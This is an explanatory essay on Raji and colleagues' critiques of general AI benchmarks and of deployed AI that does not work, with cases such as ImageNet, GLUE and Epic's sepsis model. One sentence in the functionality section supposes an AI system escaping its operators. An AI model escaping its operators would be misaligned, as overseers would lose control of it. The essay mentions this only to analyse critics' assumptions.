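# Deborah Raji and colleagues on general AI benchmarks and whether deployed AI works

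## Benchmarks, validity and the two papers

AI researchers compare their systems on shared tests called benchmarks. Many people take a high score on a famous benchmark as a sign of some broad ability, such as understanding language, and companies quote such scores to sell products. Inioluwa Deborah Raji is the first author of two papers on common assumptions about AI. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) examined what benchmark scores can show about general ability. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) examined AI products already in use and the habit of discussing them as if they worked.

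Raji describes herself on her web page as a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, interested in algorithmic auditing, or checking automated systems for errors and harms. Her earlier work included a collaboration with the Algorithmic Justice League to highlight bias in deployed AI products, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Inioluwa Deborah Raji*. Her co-authors on the benchmark paper were Emily M. Bender and Amandalynne Paullada, from the linguistics department of the University of Washington, and Emily Denton and Alex Hanna of Google Research. Raji and colleagues first presented the paper, under the same title, at a workshop of the 2020 Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the main machine learning conferences, and published the finished version at NeurIPS a year later.

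Raji wrote the functionality paper with a different team: I. Elizabeth Kumar of Brown University, Aaron Horowitz of the American Civil Liberties Union and Andrew D. Selbst of the University of California, Los Angeles. They presented it in Seoul in June 2022 at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. The two papers reflect their teams' backgrounds, as the benchmark paper uses linguistics to explain what understanding a language involves, while the functionality paper draws remedies from consumer protection law.

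### Tasks, metrics and benchmarks

A dataset is a collection of examples, usually pairing an input with the answer a system should give, such as a photograph with the name of the object in it. A system learns from training data, and researchers score it on separate test data. Raji and colleagues gave the following definitions in 2021. A *task* is a particular specification of a problem, as represented in a dataset. A *metric* summarizes performance on the dataset as a single number by totaling successes and failures on individual outputs. The most familiar metric is accuracy, the share of correct answers. A *benchmark* is one or more datasets combined with a metric, which a community of researchers has adopted to represent one or more tasks or abilities and to compare methods. The model with the best score is the "state of the art" on that task.

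Raji and colleagues had pointed out in the workshop version that a dataset becomes a benchmark only when researchers adopt it. What a benchmark stands for therefore depends partly on people who did not help make it, and much of the 2021 criticism applies to them.

"Task" is the ambiguous word in this list. *Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao, Taori and colleagues, 2021), a review that Raji co-wrote, uses it for an abstract problem, such as classifying images, with no dataset attached. The review calls a dataset plus a metric a "learning problem", and a benchmark is a learning problem that people treat as an indicator of progress on a task. Many datasets can stand in for the same task, some better than others. This usage is helpful because it separates the task from its stand-in, and the disputes over validity are about how much the two differ.

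### The Common Task Framework

Benchmarking is older than machine learning. In the 1960s, computer buyers ran benchmark programs on competing machines to choose between them. The form AI researchers now use came from speech recognition and machine translation. Liberman gives its history in *Fred Jelinek* (2010), an obituary of one of its founders.

In the 1960s John R. Pierce, a senior executive at Bell Laboratories, did great damage to both fields. He chaired the committee whose 1966 report persuaded the US government to stop funding machine translation, and in 1969 he published a letter attacking speech recognition. He wrote that its practitioners built elaborate systems that did very little or flopped in obscure ways, and that nobody gained any sure knowledge from them: "The work has been an experience, not an experiment." Jelinek, who joined IBM in 1972, responded as an engineer. His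 group compared algorithms on stable training and test sets, using a metric they had fixed in advance and could calculate by computer. In 1986 Charles Wayne started a speech recognition program at DARPA, the US military's research agency, and had whole research groups compete on the same terms.

This arrangement is the Common Task Framework, whose three parts Raji and colleagues set out in the workshop version. Organizers publish a training dataset in which each example has a list of measurements and a label. Competitors enroll, and each uses the data to try to infer a rule that predicts the label. A referee runs each submitted rule on test data the competitors have never seen and reports the score automatically. The hidden test data matter most, because a rule that merely memorizes the training examples will do badly on new ones.

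Researchers complained at first that constant testing made them feel they were back in kindergarten. But Liberman thinks the method had decisive advantages. Newcomers could enter the field easily because somebody else had defined the task and supplied the data. Funders could see steady progress even in decades without a commercial success. Small improvements added up, and by 2010 speech recognition and machine translation were workable in many applications, without any major breakthrough.

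The benchmark framework suited speech recognition and translation because each has a definite use to check the score against. A speech recognizer turns recorded speech into text, and the benchmark tests it on the same job. Anyone who doubts the benchmark can ask whether the test recordings resemble those the recognizer will process in use, and whether the metric counts the errors that matter to users. Translation fit less neatly, because human rankings of translations sometimes contradict BLEU, the widely used automatic metric, as Liao and colleagues note. Raji and colleagues argued in 2021 that the trouble began when researchers applied the same framework to "tasks" with no such use, like seeing or understanding in general.

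### ImageNet and GLUE

A general benchmark is one that people present or treat as a measure of a broad ability. The 2021 paper has two main cases, one from computer vision and one from language.

Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) introduced ImageNet, a database of photographs arranged according to WordNet, an existing hierarchy of English concepts. They gathered candidate pictures from image search engines and paid online workers to confirm that each one showed the right object. The first release held 3.2 million images in 5,247 categories, including mammals, vehicles, tools and musical instruments. It had 20 times as many categories and 100 times as many images as the small labeled datasets that most vision researchers then used, such as Caltech 101 and PASCAL. By August 2014 the database had grown to 14.2 million images in 21,841 categories.

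The competition that made ImageNet famous used only part of it. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, describe an annual contest, starting in 2010, in which programs named the objects in photographs from a list of 1,000 categories. Entrants received labeled training images and unlabeled test images, and sent their predictions to a server for scoring. The contest used the Common Task Framework on a new scale, as the 2010 PASCAL contest had 20 categories.

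Those rules don't mention vision in general. Raji and colleagues class ImageNet as a general benchmark because of its size, how its makers talked about it and how researchers received it. Fei-Fei Li, one of the makers, later called the project an attempt to map the entire world of objects. Raji and colleagues also report the makers as saying that ImageNet already covered the visual world more fully and with more variety than any other collection, but Deng and colleagues gave such coverage as an aim, which still shows their ambition.

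The language example is GLUE, the General Language Understanding Evaluation. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) assembled it from nine tasks on English sentences, using existing datasets. In one task a system judges whether a sentence is grammatical, in another whether a line from a film review is favorable, and in several whether one sentence follows from another. The designers deliberately varied the amount of training data, from 393,000 examples for one task to 634 for another. They expected this to favor systems that carry knowledge of English from task to task, because a system that learns each task from scratch has too little data for the small ones. The overall score is the plain average of the nine task scores, and the best system in the 2018 paper reached 70.0.

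A year later the best system averaged 88.4, above the 87.1 that researchers had estimated for non-expert humans. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) responded with *SuperGLUE*, a successor with eight harder tasks, two of them kept from GLUE, and added formats such as answering questions about a passage. They issued a public call for tasks, received about 30 proposals, and dropped many because of licensing problems, complex formats or too little room for improvement. (The 2021 paper attributes this procedure to GLUE, but it belongs to SuperGLUE.) They also reported that, despite the higher average, systems remained far behind people on GLUE's separate diagnostic set, which consisted of sentence pairs that experts had written to test particular points of meaning, such as negation and quantifiers. On a correlation scale for that set, systems had reached 0.42 and human annotators 0.80.

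### Construct, external and internal validity

Which of those two numbers measures language understanding, if either does, is a question of *construct validity*, or how well a test measures what people say it measures. *External validity* is how far a result on one test carries over to other data, tasks or settings. An invented example shows the difference.

Suppose a bank tests a program on 1,000 customer emails, half of them urgent, and the program sorts 920 correctly. Its maker reports 92% accuracy and claims that the program understands complaints. But in 840 of the emails, every urgent one contains the word "immediately" and none of the others do, and the program sorts all 840 correctly. In the other 160, the word doesn't help, and the program gets only 80 right, about as many as it would by guessing. The count of 920 is correct, but it reflects the program's ability to spot a word,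 so the test has poor construct validity as a measure of understanding.

The test's external validity depends on where the program is used next. At a second bank whose customers write in the same way, the program will score about 92% again, so the result carries over even though it isn't evidence of understanding. At an insurance company where the telltale word is a reliable clue in only 300 of every 1,000 emails, the program will get those 300 right plus half of the other 700, for a score of 65%. Conversely, a program that does understand complaints in English may fail on complaints in Portuguese. The English test would then have measured that ability correctly but predicted performance in the new setting poorly.

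Researchers use these terms more loosely. In 2021 Raji and colleagues called construct validity an external validity issue, which makes some sense for general benchmarks, since a claim that a model understands language is a claim about how it handles language outside the test. Liao and colleagues reviewed 107 survey papers from fields including vision, language, recommender systems and reinforcement learning. They sorted the evaluation failures they found into internal and external, with no separate category for construct validity.

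*Internal validity* concerns whether experimenters correctly measured what they set out to measure on a single benchmark. Often they did not. About 10% of the test images in CIFAR-100, a popular image dataset, had duplicates in the training data, and removing them cut models' performance by as much as 14% in relative terms. In machine translation, unreported choices in computing BLEU could shift a score by 1.8 points, while only 0.14 points separated the top two systems on one dataset. The studies in the review found little or no overfitting, in which models fit the particular test examples and little else, even though researchers had reused the same popular test sets for a decade.

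The external failures are more like the case of the bank's emails. Some programs meant to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays had instead learned to detect chest drains, the tubes that doctors insert to treat the condition. When researchers filtered out the images with drains, performance fell by more than 20% on clinically relevant subsets. Progress on a benchmark also carries over to some datasets more than others. Progress on ImageNet went along with progress on CIFAR-10, another set of everyday photographs, but models with higher ImageNet accuracy were not likely to do better on chest X-rays. To see how often researchers check whether results carry over, Liao and colleagues randomly sampled conference papers from 2016 to 2021. Of the 103 that used benchmarks, more than 65% tested on three datasets or fewer.

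Fixing a benchmark's internal faults would not address the 2021 paper's criticism. Even with perfect labels and no duplicates, GLUE would still consist of nine tasks on English sentences.

### What each paper claims

In the 2021 paper, Raji and colleagues argue that no dataset can measure a general ability such as vision or language understanding. Every dataset is finite and comes from particular sources, so a score on it cannot support a claim about ability independent of context, however large the dataset is. The title refers to a 1974 *Sesame Street* book in which the monster Grover visits a museum that supposedly holds everything in the world, opens a door marked "Everything Else", and finds himself outside. Raji and colleagues set aside artificial general intelligence, the idea of a machine with the whole range of human abilities, to examine claims about one kind of skill, which they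 consider a logically prior question. They still want researchers to use benchmarks for concrete tasks in a stated context. They call the work a position paper and support it with argument and with examples of how people built and used a few benchmarks. The earlier workshop version reached much the same conclusion but did not center on construct validity.

In the 2022 paper, Raji and colleagues claim that many deployed AI systems do not work, and that scholars, journalists and policymakers pay too little attention to this. In much of the debate about AI's harms, people assume without saying so that the systems work, which Raji and colleagues call the functionality assumption. They want people to ask first whether a product works, because one that does not has no benefits to weigh against its drawbacks.

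Raji and colleagues admit that "functionality" is hard to define. Defining it as fitness for the intended use doesn't quite work, because some intended uses are impossible. Meeting the vendor's specification isn't enough when the specification is too weak for the problem, and meeting the expectations of everyone affected would include most of AI ethics. So they instead classify how systems fail, using reported cases.

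The two papers overlap in a few places. "AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark" (2021) criticizes companies that quote benchmark scores in their marketing. "The Fallacy of AI Functionality" (2022) cites the earlier paper on AI's claims to generality and borrows the distinction between internal and external validity from the review by Liao and colleagues. But neither paper's thesis depends on the other's. A program that reads invoices may work well even if its language model's "general understanding" score means very little, and a hospital's risk calculator may work badly even if nobody credited it with general ability or ran it on a benchmark that claimed to measure one.

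## The 2021 argument that no dataset measures general ability

In their 2021 paper, Raji and colleagues find faults in general benchmarks similar to those of the museum in the Grover story. The museum sorts the world into rooms such as "The Carrot Room", "The Tall Hall" and a room for things you find on a wall. Some rooms are oddly narrow, others are so vague that nearly anything would fit, and the choice of rooms has no apparent reason. Grover finds a big rock in "The Hall of Very, Very Light Things", decides there has been a mistake, and moves it to the hall for heavy things, although it is light compared with the trailer truck there. Raji and colleagues argue that benchmark makers choose tasks for convenience and treat data from a few places as if it had no particular origin, and that other people then read too much into the scores.

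### Tasks, data and scores

A task can be defined by a description, such as translating English into German, or by a dataset of inputs and their correct outputs. Raji and colleagues take this distinction from the linguist David Schlangen. They argue that machine learning researchers tend to let the dataset define the task, and that they build general benchmarks from whatever is easily available. A serious test of general ability would require choosing tasks systematically, or from a theory of that ability.

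ImageNet's categories came from 12 branches of WordNet, ranging from reptiles and fruit to furniture and geological formations. WordNet's makers had built it for another field, and no theory of vision explains the choice of those 12 branches. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) point out in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, a philosophical study of benchmarks, that the ImageNet contest's 1,000 categories include 120 breeds of dog. Telling dogs apart therefore makes up 12% of a supposedly general test, though the organizers included the breeds deliberately, to test fine distinctions.

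Raji and colleagues make the same complaint about language benchmarks. It applies to SuperGLUE, whose makers filtered task proposals largely on practical grounds, and to GLUE, whose makers reused existing datasets. Every GLUE task involves judging one sentence or a pair of sentences. None tests pragmatics, which covers how people mean more than they literally say.

GLUE also mixes knowledge of English with knowledge of the world. Knowledge of a language is fairly self-contained, and a reader can reuse it on almost any text. World knowledge is open-ended. For example, to understand why someone is annoyed about ice cream left in a car, you have to know about heat, cars and ice cream. Understanding also involves guessing what the other speaker has in mind, which Raji and colleagues think text-only tasks cannot test thoroughly. The open-endedness of world knowledge matters more to their conclusion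 than the haphazard choice of tasks, because it would remain a problem even if a better committee chose the tasks.

The data also come from a narrow range of places and languages. Of the images in the 2011 version of ImageNet whose country of origin researchers could determine, 45% came from the United States and 1% from China. ImageNet's makers had tried to widen the range by translating their search queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. But other researchers found that Hindi queries would have produced a very different dataset, with different pictures for "wedding" and "spice". GLUE covers only English. Raji and colleagues doubt that making datasets larger would fix this, because ImageNet's makers had reported that its size was already limiting how much they could check by hand.

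Raji and colleagues quote Kiri Wagstaff, a machine learning researcher who complained in 2012 that "legions" of her colleagues had chased the best classifier for irises or mushrooms, two standard test problems, with no visible effect on botany or mycology. She also objected to averaging scores across problems. An accuracy of 80% might be good enough for irises, but someone deciding whether a mushroom is safe to eat would want 99% or more. An average counts a point gained on either problem equally, and GLUE's overall score has the same defect.

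Companies have drawn even looser conclusions. In January 2021 Microsoft announced that its DeBERTa model had passed human performance on SuperGLUE, which it called "an important milestone toward general AI". Baidu, the Chinese search company, cheated on ImageNet to improve its marketing claims. These cases show that people misuse scores, though they could misuse scores from a perfectly valid test in the same way. Raji and colleagues also accept that the benchmarks helped research, and say that the current deep learning movement would not have been possible without ImageNet.

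### The proposed alternatives

Raji and colleagues want benchmarks to be used for concrete tasks in a stated context, and other methods to be used for studying broad abilities. They explain the difference through the origin of the word "benchmark", which was a mark on a building that showed where a surveyor had set up a level surface for measuring. Surveyors try to learn the shape of the land, not who has walked furthest along one path.

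Several of the alternatives change how researchers choose test items. An ordinary test set is a sample from a larger dataset, so it consists mostly of common kinds of example. In a test suite, researchers write items to cover each kind they care about, however rare. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru similarly balanced the test photographs by gender and skin type in their 2018 audit of commercial face analysis products. They found that error rates were highest for darker-skinned women, a difference that couldn't be seen in the overall accuracy figures. Adversarial testers look for pairs of nearly identical examples where a system gets one right and the other wrong.

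In error analysis, researchers study a system's mistakes and may notice, for example, that a translation program often fails on sentences with "not", a serious fault that barely affects the usual metrics. They can also change one detail of an input, such as the group a person belongs to, and see whether the output changes. In ablation testing, they remove parts of a system one at a time to learn what each contributes. They can also study properties of the model apart from its answers, including its energy use, memory needs and stability when the training data change slightly.

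None of these methods ranks systems quickly, which Raji and colleagues regard as an advantage. Like any benchmark, the methods are finite, so they cannot prove that a system has general understanding. But they are good at finding failures, and a few clear failures are enough to refute a claim that a system understands English in general. Raji and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that GLUE already contained a tool of this kind, its expert-written diagnostic set.

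Raji and colleagues reject the idea that a bigger benchmark with more tasks would solve the problem. In terms of their story, the cure for the museum's problems "is not to add more rooms". In their view, no dataset can be independent of context, however large it is.

### The finite-test objection

Most of the evidence so far shows that particular people built or used particular benchmarks badly. A team with more money could photograph weddings in India, write tasks in forty languages and hire linguists to choose them. Raji and colleagues claim that no dataset could ever measure general ability, even in principle, and examples of bad benchmarks can't establish that, however many there are.

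The museum comparison makes the claim look easier to prove than it is. No building can hold everything in the world, but a test can sample its subject, as doctors do when they learn about all of a patient's blood from a few milliliters. Every test is finite, including those that Raji and her co-authors recommend, so GLUE can't be flawed just because it is finite.

Freiesleben and Zezulka set out the statistics that make a finite test informative. Suppose a model f faces n test items, each with an input xᵢ and a correct answer yᵢ, and let the loss ℓ be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The benchmark gives the empirical error:

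R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

What researchers usually want is the expected error, the average over the whole population from which the items came:

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

The empirical error is a good estimate of the expected error if the model is independent of the test items, the items are independent random draws from one population, and there are enough of them. Often a fairly small number is enough. If a model answers 800 out of 1,000 randomly drawn questions correctly, its accuracy on the whole population is 80%, give or take about 2.5 percentage points at 95% confidence. The margin is practically the same whether the population holds a million questions or infinitely many.

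The random draw is the hard condition to meet. An accountant can draw at random from last year's invoices because they form a definite set. Nobody has such a set for language understanding, or an agreed way to decide how much each kind of task should count. In a hypothetical example, program A gets 90% on questions about single sentences and 50% on questions about conversations, while program B gets 70% on both. If questions about sentences make up 80% of the population, A wins by 82% to 70%. If they make up 30%, B wins by 70% to 62%. The term "language understanding" doesn't determine which mixture is right, and benchmark makers pick one without saying so whenever they choose the tasks.

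The argument of principle therefore depends on the premise that a general ability has no defined population of tasks. With that premise, it is a good argument against reading a score as a sample estimate of general ability. It does not rule out very broad benchmarks, though it seems to. Anyone can define a broad population, such as all the English documents that office workers at 500 named companies wrote last year, and a random sample would support conclusions about the whole. Raji and colleagues would presumably accept such a sample as a benchmark with a stated context, even though it covers far more than GLUE does.

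WeatherBench, a benchmark for weather forecasting programs, is broad but well defined. It covers the whole globe, and its makers used meteorological theory to choose what the programs must predict, including temperature, precipitation and extreme weather. Freiesleben and Zezulka judge that it represents its subject well, but they still would not have an energy company choose a program by its rank. The standard metrics don't account for how much harm different mistakes do, and the company needs estimates of uncertainty that some high-scoring programs don't provide.

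A test can also measure a general ability without sampling. An optician's chart has a few dozen letters, and nobody drew them at random from the things people look at. It still helps judge whether someone can read road signs, because optics explains how letter size relates to sharpness of sight. If we had a comparable theory of language understanding, a finite dataset might measure that ability too. Raji and colleagues seem to allow for this when they say that tasks should come from theories of cognitive abilities, which is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that no dataset could work. Their points about world knowledge and other people's minds are reasons to doubt that such a theory is close, but they don't prove that it is impossible.

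### What would justify the inference

Freiesleben and Zezulka write the step from scores to conclusions as M(F) ∧ A → I, meaning that the measured scores M of a set of models F, together with assumptions A, imply the conclusion I. If the conclusion is only about the population that supplied the test items, the sampling conditions are enough. A conclusion about other datasets also requires that results stay stable when the data, the exact problem or the metric changes. A conclusion about an abstract task like image classification further requires that the dataset and metric represent that task properly.

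They apply this to ImageNet, where reported error rates fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015. They conclude that these are not error rates for image classification in general, partly because that task is only vaguely defined beyond the list of datasets people use for it. The contest's scoring adds to the problem. About 20% of the images have several plausible labels but only one official label. To compensate, the organizers let programs make five guesses, so a program that guessed "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan" for a picture of a miniature schnauzer got full marks. Freiesleben and Zezulka do accept ImageNet as evidence of which models classify images better, because rankings carried over to other datasets much better than error rates did.

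For an ability, the missing assumption is a theory of what the ability is and how it produces answers. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, argue that evaluators already rely on such theories without stating them. Anyone who reports average accuracy is using classical test theory, in which an observed score φ is a true score θ plus a random error ε that averages out to zero:

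φ = θ + ε

Item response theory, which test designers use for many standardized exams, instead treats ability as a hidden quantity and accounts for each question's difficulty. In the simplest version, the probability of a correct answer is σ(θ − b), where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. A model with ability 1 would get 73% of questions of difficulty 0 right, and 27% of questions of difficulty 2. Other theories replace the single ability with a list of skills and specify which ones each question requires.

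Jo and Wilson tested seven open-source language models on eight tasks, with each question in several wordings, and interpreted the same answers under four theories. Average accuracy and item response theory mostly ranked the models alike. But one model that was equally accurate on a sarcasm task and a word-category task had a lower ability score for sarcasm, because the sarcasm questions were easier. The choice of theory mattered more for individual skills. Under one skill theory, poor answers about which film to recommend could only mean weak social reasoning. The models' social reasoning scores were markedly higher under another theory, in which such answers could also mean a lack of world knowledge.

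So a claim like "this model is good at social reasoning" depends on both the model's answers and the evaluator's list of skills. Jo and Wilson offer their list as a demonstration and do not claim that any of the theories is the correct one. They also warn that all of these theories came from the study of people, whose slips psychologists can more reasonably treat as random. Language models react systematically to wording and formatting. A typical benchmark words each question only one way, and the same few people usually write all the questions, so the effects of wording may not cancel out. Jo and Wilson show what would be needed to justify the inference that Raji and colleagues reject, but they do not supply a theory good enough to justify it.

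### Reception among researchers

Raji and colleagues thank Sam Bowman and Julian Michael, who both helped create GLUE, one of the benchmarks they criticize, for comments on drafts. They also quote a 2021 paper in which Bowman and George Dahl conceded that validity is hard to formalize and that they knew of no simple test for it.

Later researchers have often cited the paper for something milder than its thesis. Freiesleben and Zezulka credit it with the view that a benchmark can represent only a well-specified task, but when they discuss general abilities, they cite it for the weaker claim that the more complex an ability is, the greater the risk that a benchmark misses important parts of it or measures something else. Jo and Wilson cite it on external validity, for the concern that scores often fail to carry over to real use. Researchers can accept either of these milder claims and still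 build broad benchmarks, provided they are careful about what they conclude.

Freiesleben and Zezulka also find it ironic that researchers now cite benchmark scores as evidence for claims about the general abilities of language models, because funders adopted benchmarks in the 1980s to move AI away from grand promises and toward concrete problems.

### From measuring ability to testing safety

Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres reached a further conclusion in "The TESCREAL Bundle", a 2024 paper mostly about the ideologies they see behind efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). They argue that engineers can use standard methods to evaluate a system with a specific application, but that undefined systems like AGI "cannot be appropriately tested for safety", in the words of the abstract reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society. They call such systems "unscoped".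 According to a summary by Jaiswal (2025), they say that nobody can design appropriate tests to determine what an unscoped system should and should not be used for, and they urge researchers to build well-scoped systems instead.

One of their examples is Galactica, a language model that Meta advertised as able to summarize papers, solve math problems and more. Users got it to produce authoritative-sounding nonsense, and Meta withdrew the public demonstration after three days. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* lists Greene (2022) and Khlaaf (2023) as the sources for this part of the argument, not the 2021 benchmark paper.

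Raji and colleagues argued in 2021 that a score cannot establish an ability across all contexts. To reach the conclusion about safety, one must also assume that a safety test needs a defined use to test against, and that no set of narrower tests can take its place. The security company Trail of Bits stated the need for a defined use in *ToB NTIA Comments*, its comments to a US government agency. It called the safety of generative models "intractable" to evaluate because their developers had not defined an operational envelope, meaning the conditions in which a system is supposed to work. But the company also proposed defining those conditions, as regulators had done for vehicles. On that view, the same general model becomes testable once somebody limits its use.

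*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) had already proposed another way around the problem. It suggested that evaluators invent hypothetical applications for an open-ended system and test it in those. For example, a team could treat a chatbot as a homework helper for teenagers and look for the harms that matter there. This answers the objection that there is nothing to test against, but it doesn't cover uses that nobody thought of, and the paper concedes that evaluation cannot catch every risk.

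Other researchers describe such testing as very difficult, without calling it impossible. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) says generality makes safety evaluation "orders of magnitude more difficult" because nobody can try every combination of tasks. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) calls strong assurances against harm "extremely difficult with current methods". Gebru and Torres are right if "appropriately tested" means assurance for every possible use, but a hospital that wants a general model only to draft discharge letters can test it on that task.

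Published criticism of Gebru and Torres has addressed parts of their paper other than the testing argument. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, asks whether their label for the ideologies is informative, and *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) warns that skeptics of AGI, including Gebru and Torres, risk treating ideas about it as more uniform than they are. Neither objection would undermine the testing argument, because it doesn't depend on the label or the ideologies.

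*Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, a former engineer's post on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, accepts much of the premise. The engineer writes that a bridge designer knows exactly what a bridge must do and under what loads, but that nobody could write such a specification for an AI that founds and runs companies, and its value would lie in doing things nobody had thought of. Safe test conditions would also differ greatly from the conditions of use. The engineer concludes that people would have to understand such a system well enough to predict its behavior outside the tests.

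## The 2022 evidence from reported AI failures

"The Fallacy of AI Functionality" is about products that organizations had already bought and used. One of its first examples is MIDAS, a program that Michigan used to look for fraud in unemployment claims. It falsely flagged more than 20,000 people, including a father of two who had to file for bankruptcy before the state cleared him. A more transparent MIDAS would not have helped him much, because the accusation would still have been false.

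### The functionality assumption

Companies that sell AI have an obvious reason to say it works. Raji and colleagues were more surprised that critics of AI so often assume it works too. They found this functionality assumption in ethics guidelines, research on fairness, and warnings about misuse and loss of control.

Guidelines for organizations typically cover using AI fairly, openly and with respect for privacy, which makes sense only if the AI is worth using. Fairness researchers often ask whether a program treats groups of people equally. But a hiring program that secretly picks applicants by tossing a coin will select men and women at about the same rate and make mistakes about equally often for both, so it will pass several common fairness tests while being useless to the employer. People who warn about misuse and loss of control assume even more, because a system has to work very well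 before it can help a criminal much or escape its operators.

Raji and colleagues support this diagnosis mostly with examples, so it is hard to say how common the assumption was in 2022. The coin-tossing program shows why the assumption matters even if only some critics make it.

### The 283 cases

To show that the assumption is unsafe, Raji and colleagues collected failures from a repository of more than 800 incidents, crowdsourced from journalism professionals. They kept 283 incidents from 2012 to 2021 in which the product supposedly used AI or similar data-driven methods and the reported harm came from a failure of the technology itself. They then tagged each case with a cause of failure, met between rounds to merge and regroup the tags, and ended up with ten types of failure in four groups.

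| Group | Types of failure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | Conceptually impossible; practically impossible | Predictive policing |
| Engineering failures | Design failures; implementation failures; missing safety features | Epic's sepsis model |
| Post-deployment failures | Robustness issues; failure under adversarial attacks; unanticipated interactions | Las Vegas police photographs |
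| Communication failures | Falsified or overstated capabilities; misrepresented capabilities | Microsoft's translation claim |

A task is conceptually impossible if nothing connects the data to what the program is supposed to predict, as when a program is meant to identify criminals by their faces. It is practically impossible if a connection exists but nobody can get the right data. A safety feature is missing when engineers could have expected a fault and did nothing to make it harmless. For example, one smoke and carbon monoxide alarm let people silence it by waving, but its sensor sometimes registered other movements as a wave.

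Raji and colleagues chose their detailed examples from news reports and academic studies to illustrate the types of failure. The examples therefore explain the types well, but they are not typical cases drawn from the 283.

**Predictive policing** programs forecast where crimes will happen or who will commit them. They need accurate records of past crimes to learn from, but police records contain only the crimes that somebody reported or an officer noticed. Victims report some crimes more than others, and officers find more crime where they patrol more. Raji and colleagues conclude that the necessary data do not exist and never will. That seems too strong as a claim about every kind of crime. Most owners report a stolen car, if only to claim the insurance, so the records for forecasting car theft are much better than those for forecasting drug dealing.

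The Las Vegas police used a facial recognition program that needs a reasonably clear picture of the suspect. Records obtained by Motherboard, a technology news site, showed that the police used photographs classed as "non-suitable" in almost half of one year's searches. Such photographs make a false match more likely. Raji and colleagues put some of the blame on the product, because its designers could have added warnings or made it reject bad photographs. The records do not show how many people were wrongly identified from these photographs.

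Microsoft announced in 2018 that its software translated Chinese news into English as well as people did. Its evaluators had compared sentences one at a time. When other researchers showed whole documents to professional translators, the translators preferred the human versions. The software may still have been very good, but the company's claim went further than its test, much like the claims about general ability that the 2021 paper criticizes.

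### The Epic sepsis model

The fourth example, a program that predicts sepsis, is the easiest to check because other researchers have measured its performance several times. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and one in three patients who die in a hospital has it. Epic Systems, which sells medical records software, released the program in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The program gives each patient a new risk score every 15 minutes.

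Andrew Wong and colleagues tested the sepsis prediction program in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). They reviewed 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. At the alert threshold they studied, the program missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). It still raised alerts for 6,971 patients, only about 12% of whom had sepsis. Doctors were already treating many of the sepsis patients it identified, and only 183 of those patients had not received antibiotics in time.

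The usual summary of such a program's performance is the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect program has an AUC of 1, and one that guesses has 0.5. Epic's program had an AUC of 0.63 in Michigan, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

Raji and colleagues are right that the program performed badly. They also credit the study with a finding about demographic groups, but its abstract reports none. The abstract does describe the program's "discrimination" as poor, but in medical statistics that word means the ability to tell patients who have a condition from patients who don't.

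In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, gave two reasons for the gap between Epic's results and theirs. Epic had identified sepsis cases from hospital bills, which are an unreliable record of who was ill. It had also counted sepsis as starting when a doctor intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A program developed this way learns to predict what doctors have already noticed, but doctors need the most help with the cases they miss. Singh said Epic's analysis was not wrong, and that the two sides defined sepsis differently. The program worked tolerably well by Epic's definition, but that definition was a poor one for patients.

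The problem found at Michigan extended to other hospitals. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies covering 922,754 patients and found an average AUC of 0.65. Results varied widely between hospitals, so the average is a poor guide to what any one hospital should expect.

In 2022, Epic released a new version of its sepsis model that each hospital system can adjust using data from its own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems and ran both versions on the same patients. The new version had an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92, and the old one between 0.65 and 0.84. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the new version's alerts were correct,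 compared with 7% to 14% for the old one.

These results exclude patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against using the scores that early. Those patients made up between 10% and 30% of all sepsis cases at the four sites. Even so, the new version is clearly better, which supports calling the original problem an engineering failure, since better engineering would not have helped if the task were impossible. But hospitals do not always replace a bad product when a better one appears. In August 2025, Epic counted 95 healthcare organizations using the new version and more than 100 still using the old one.

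### What the collection can show

The 2022 abstract begins, "Deployed AI systems often do not work." The 283 cases cannot establish that failure is frequent, because the collection includes only cases where something went wrong, and nobody counted the systems that worked. 283 failures would be an alarming number if organizations had deployed 1,000 AI systems in those ten years, but a tiny one if they had deployed a million.

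The true number of failures could also be much higher than 283. Journalists can report only the failures they hear about, and a person who is refused a flat or a loan may never learn that a program was involved. Journalists also rarely cover products that work, so the collection can't be used to estimate even a rough failure rate. The taxonomy doesn't give the number of cases of each type, so a regulator can't use it to find out which kind of failure is most common. To measure how often AI fails, somebody would have to take a random sample of products in use and test each one the way the Michigan researchers tested a single product.

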